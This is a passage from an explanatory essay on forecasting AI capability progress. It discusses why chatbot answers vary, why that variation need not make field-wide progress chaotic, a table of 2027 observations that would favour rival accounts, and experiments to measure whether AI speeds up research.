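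The forecasters were right to revise their views, since the measured pace was faster than they had thought likely. But the data show only that Anthropic's progress has sped up. One year of unusually fast growth is not enough to tell whether progress will hold steady at the faster pace or keep accelerating.

### Unstable answers and chaos

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, partly because it chooses words at random. Answers can vary even without this randomness. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. The difference may disappear or grow as the model runs. If two words are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that word. A rounding error changed the result of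 Lorenz's weather simulation in a similar way.

AI progress can be predictable even when a model's individual answers are sensitive to small changes, much as the average climate can be predictable even when individual storms are not. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and every answer varies independently between runs. Its total score then typically varies by only about 1.4 percentage points, so a forecaster can predict the score well without knowing which questions the model will get right.

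AI progress would be chaotic only if small differences in the state of the whole field grew until they changed its course. The capabilities index shows little sign of this. Globaia counts 12 changes of leading company since March 2023, yet the best score kept rising. When one company's training run goes badly, a rival's model can take the lead, so an accident affects who is ahead more than how far AI has advanced. Competition would protect the trend less if one company's AI began improving itself much faster than the others could match. A feedback loop would then magnify a small lead, but this steady growth would still not be chaos, because progress would not vary unpredictably within fixed bounds.

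### Observations that would favour each account

The accounts predict different results for 2027. The figures below use a scale on which one old year of progress is worth 15 points.

| Account | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The old trend returns after a one-off gain | New models gain about 15 points in 2027 |
| A lasting structural break made progress faster but steady | They gain about 30 points, at an even pace through the year |
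| A feedback loop has started | They gain 60 to 75 points, mostly in the second half of the year |
| An unforeseeable discovery changes the trend | One company jumps ahead with a new method, and others catch up after learning it |
| AI progress is chaotic | Small accidents in research repeatedly lead to large and growing differences in the pace of the whole field |

A year of slow progress would be hard to interpret if companies had deliberately held back, and fast progress would be hard to measure if models already scored nearly perfectly on most tests. Companies could help by publishing results for unreleased models and including enough difficult new tests each year.

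Even a gain of 60 points wouldn't prove that AI had caused it. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers do comparable projects with and without AI, which METR says would be extremely informative but hard to organise. A company could run a small version by randomly choosing which projects may use its newest model. The projects would need to run long enough for the company to count finished results, since counting lines of code and asking researchers for their own estimates have already produced very different results.
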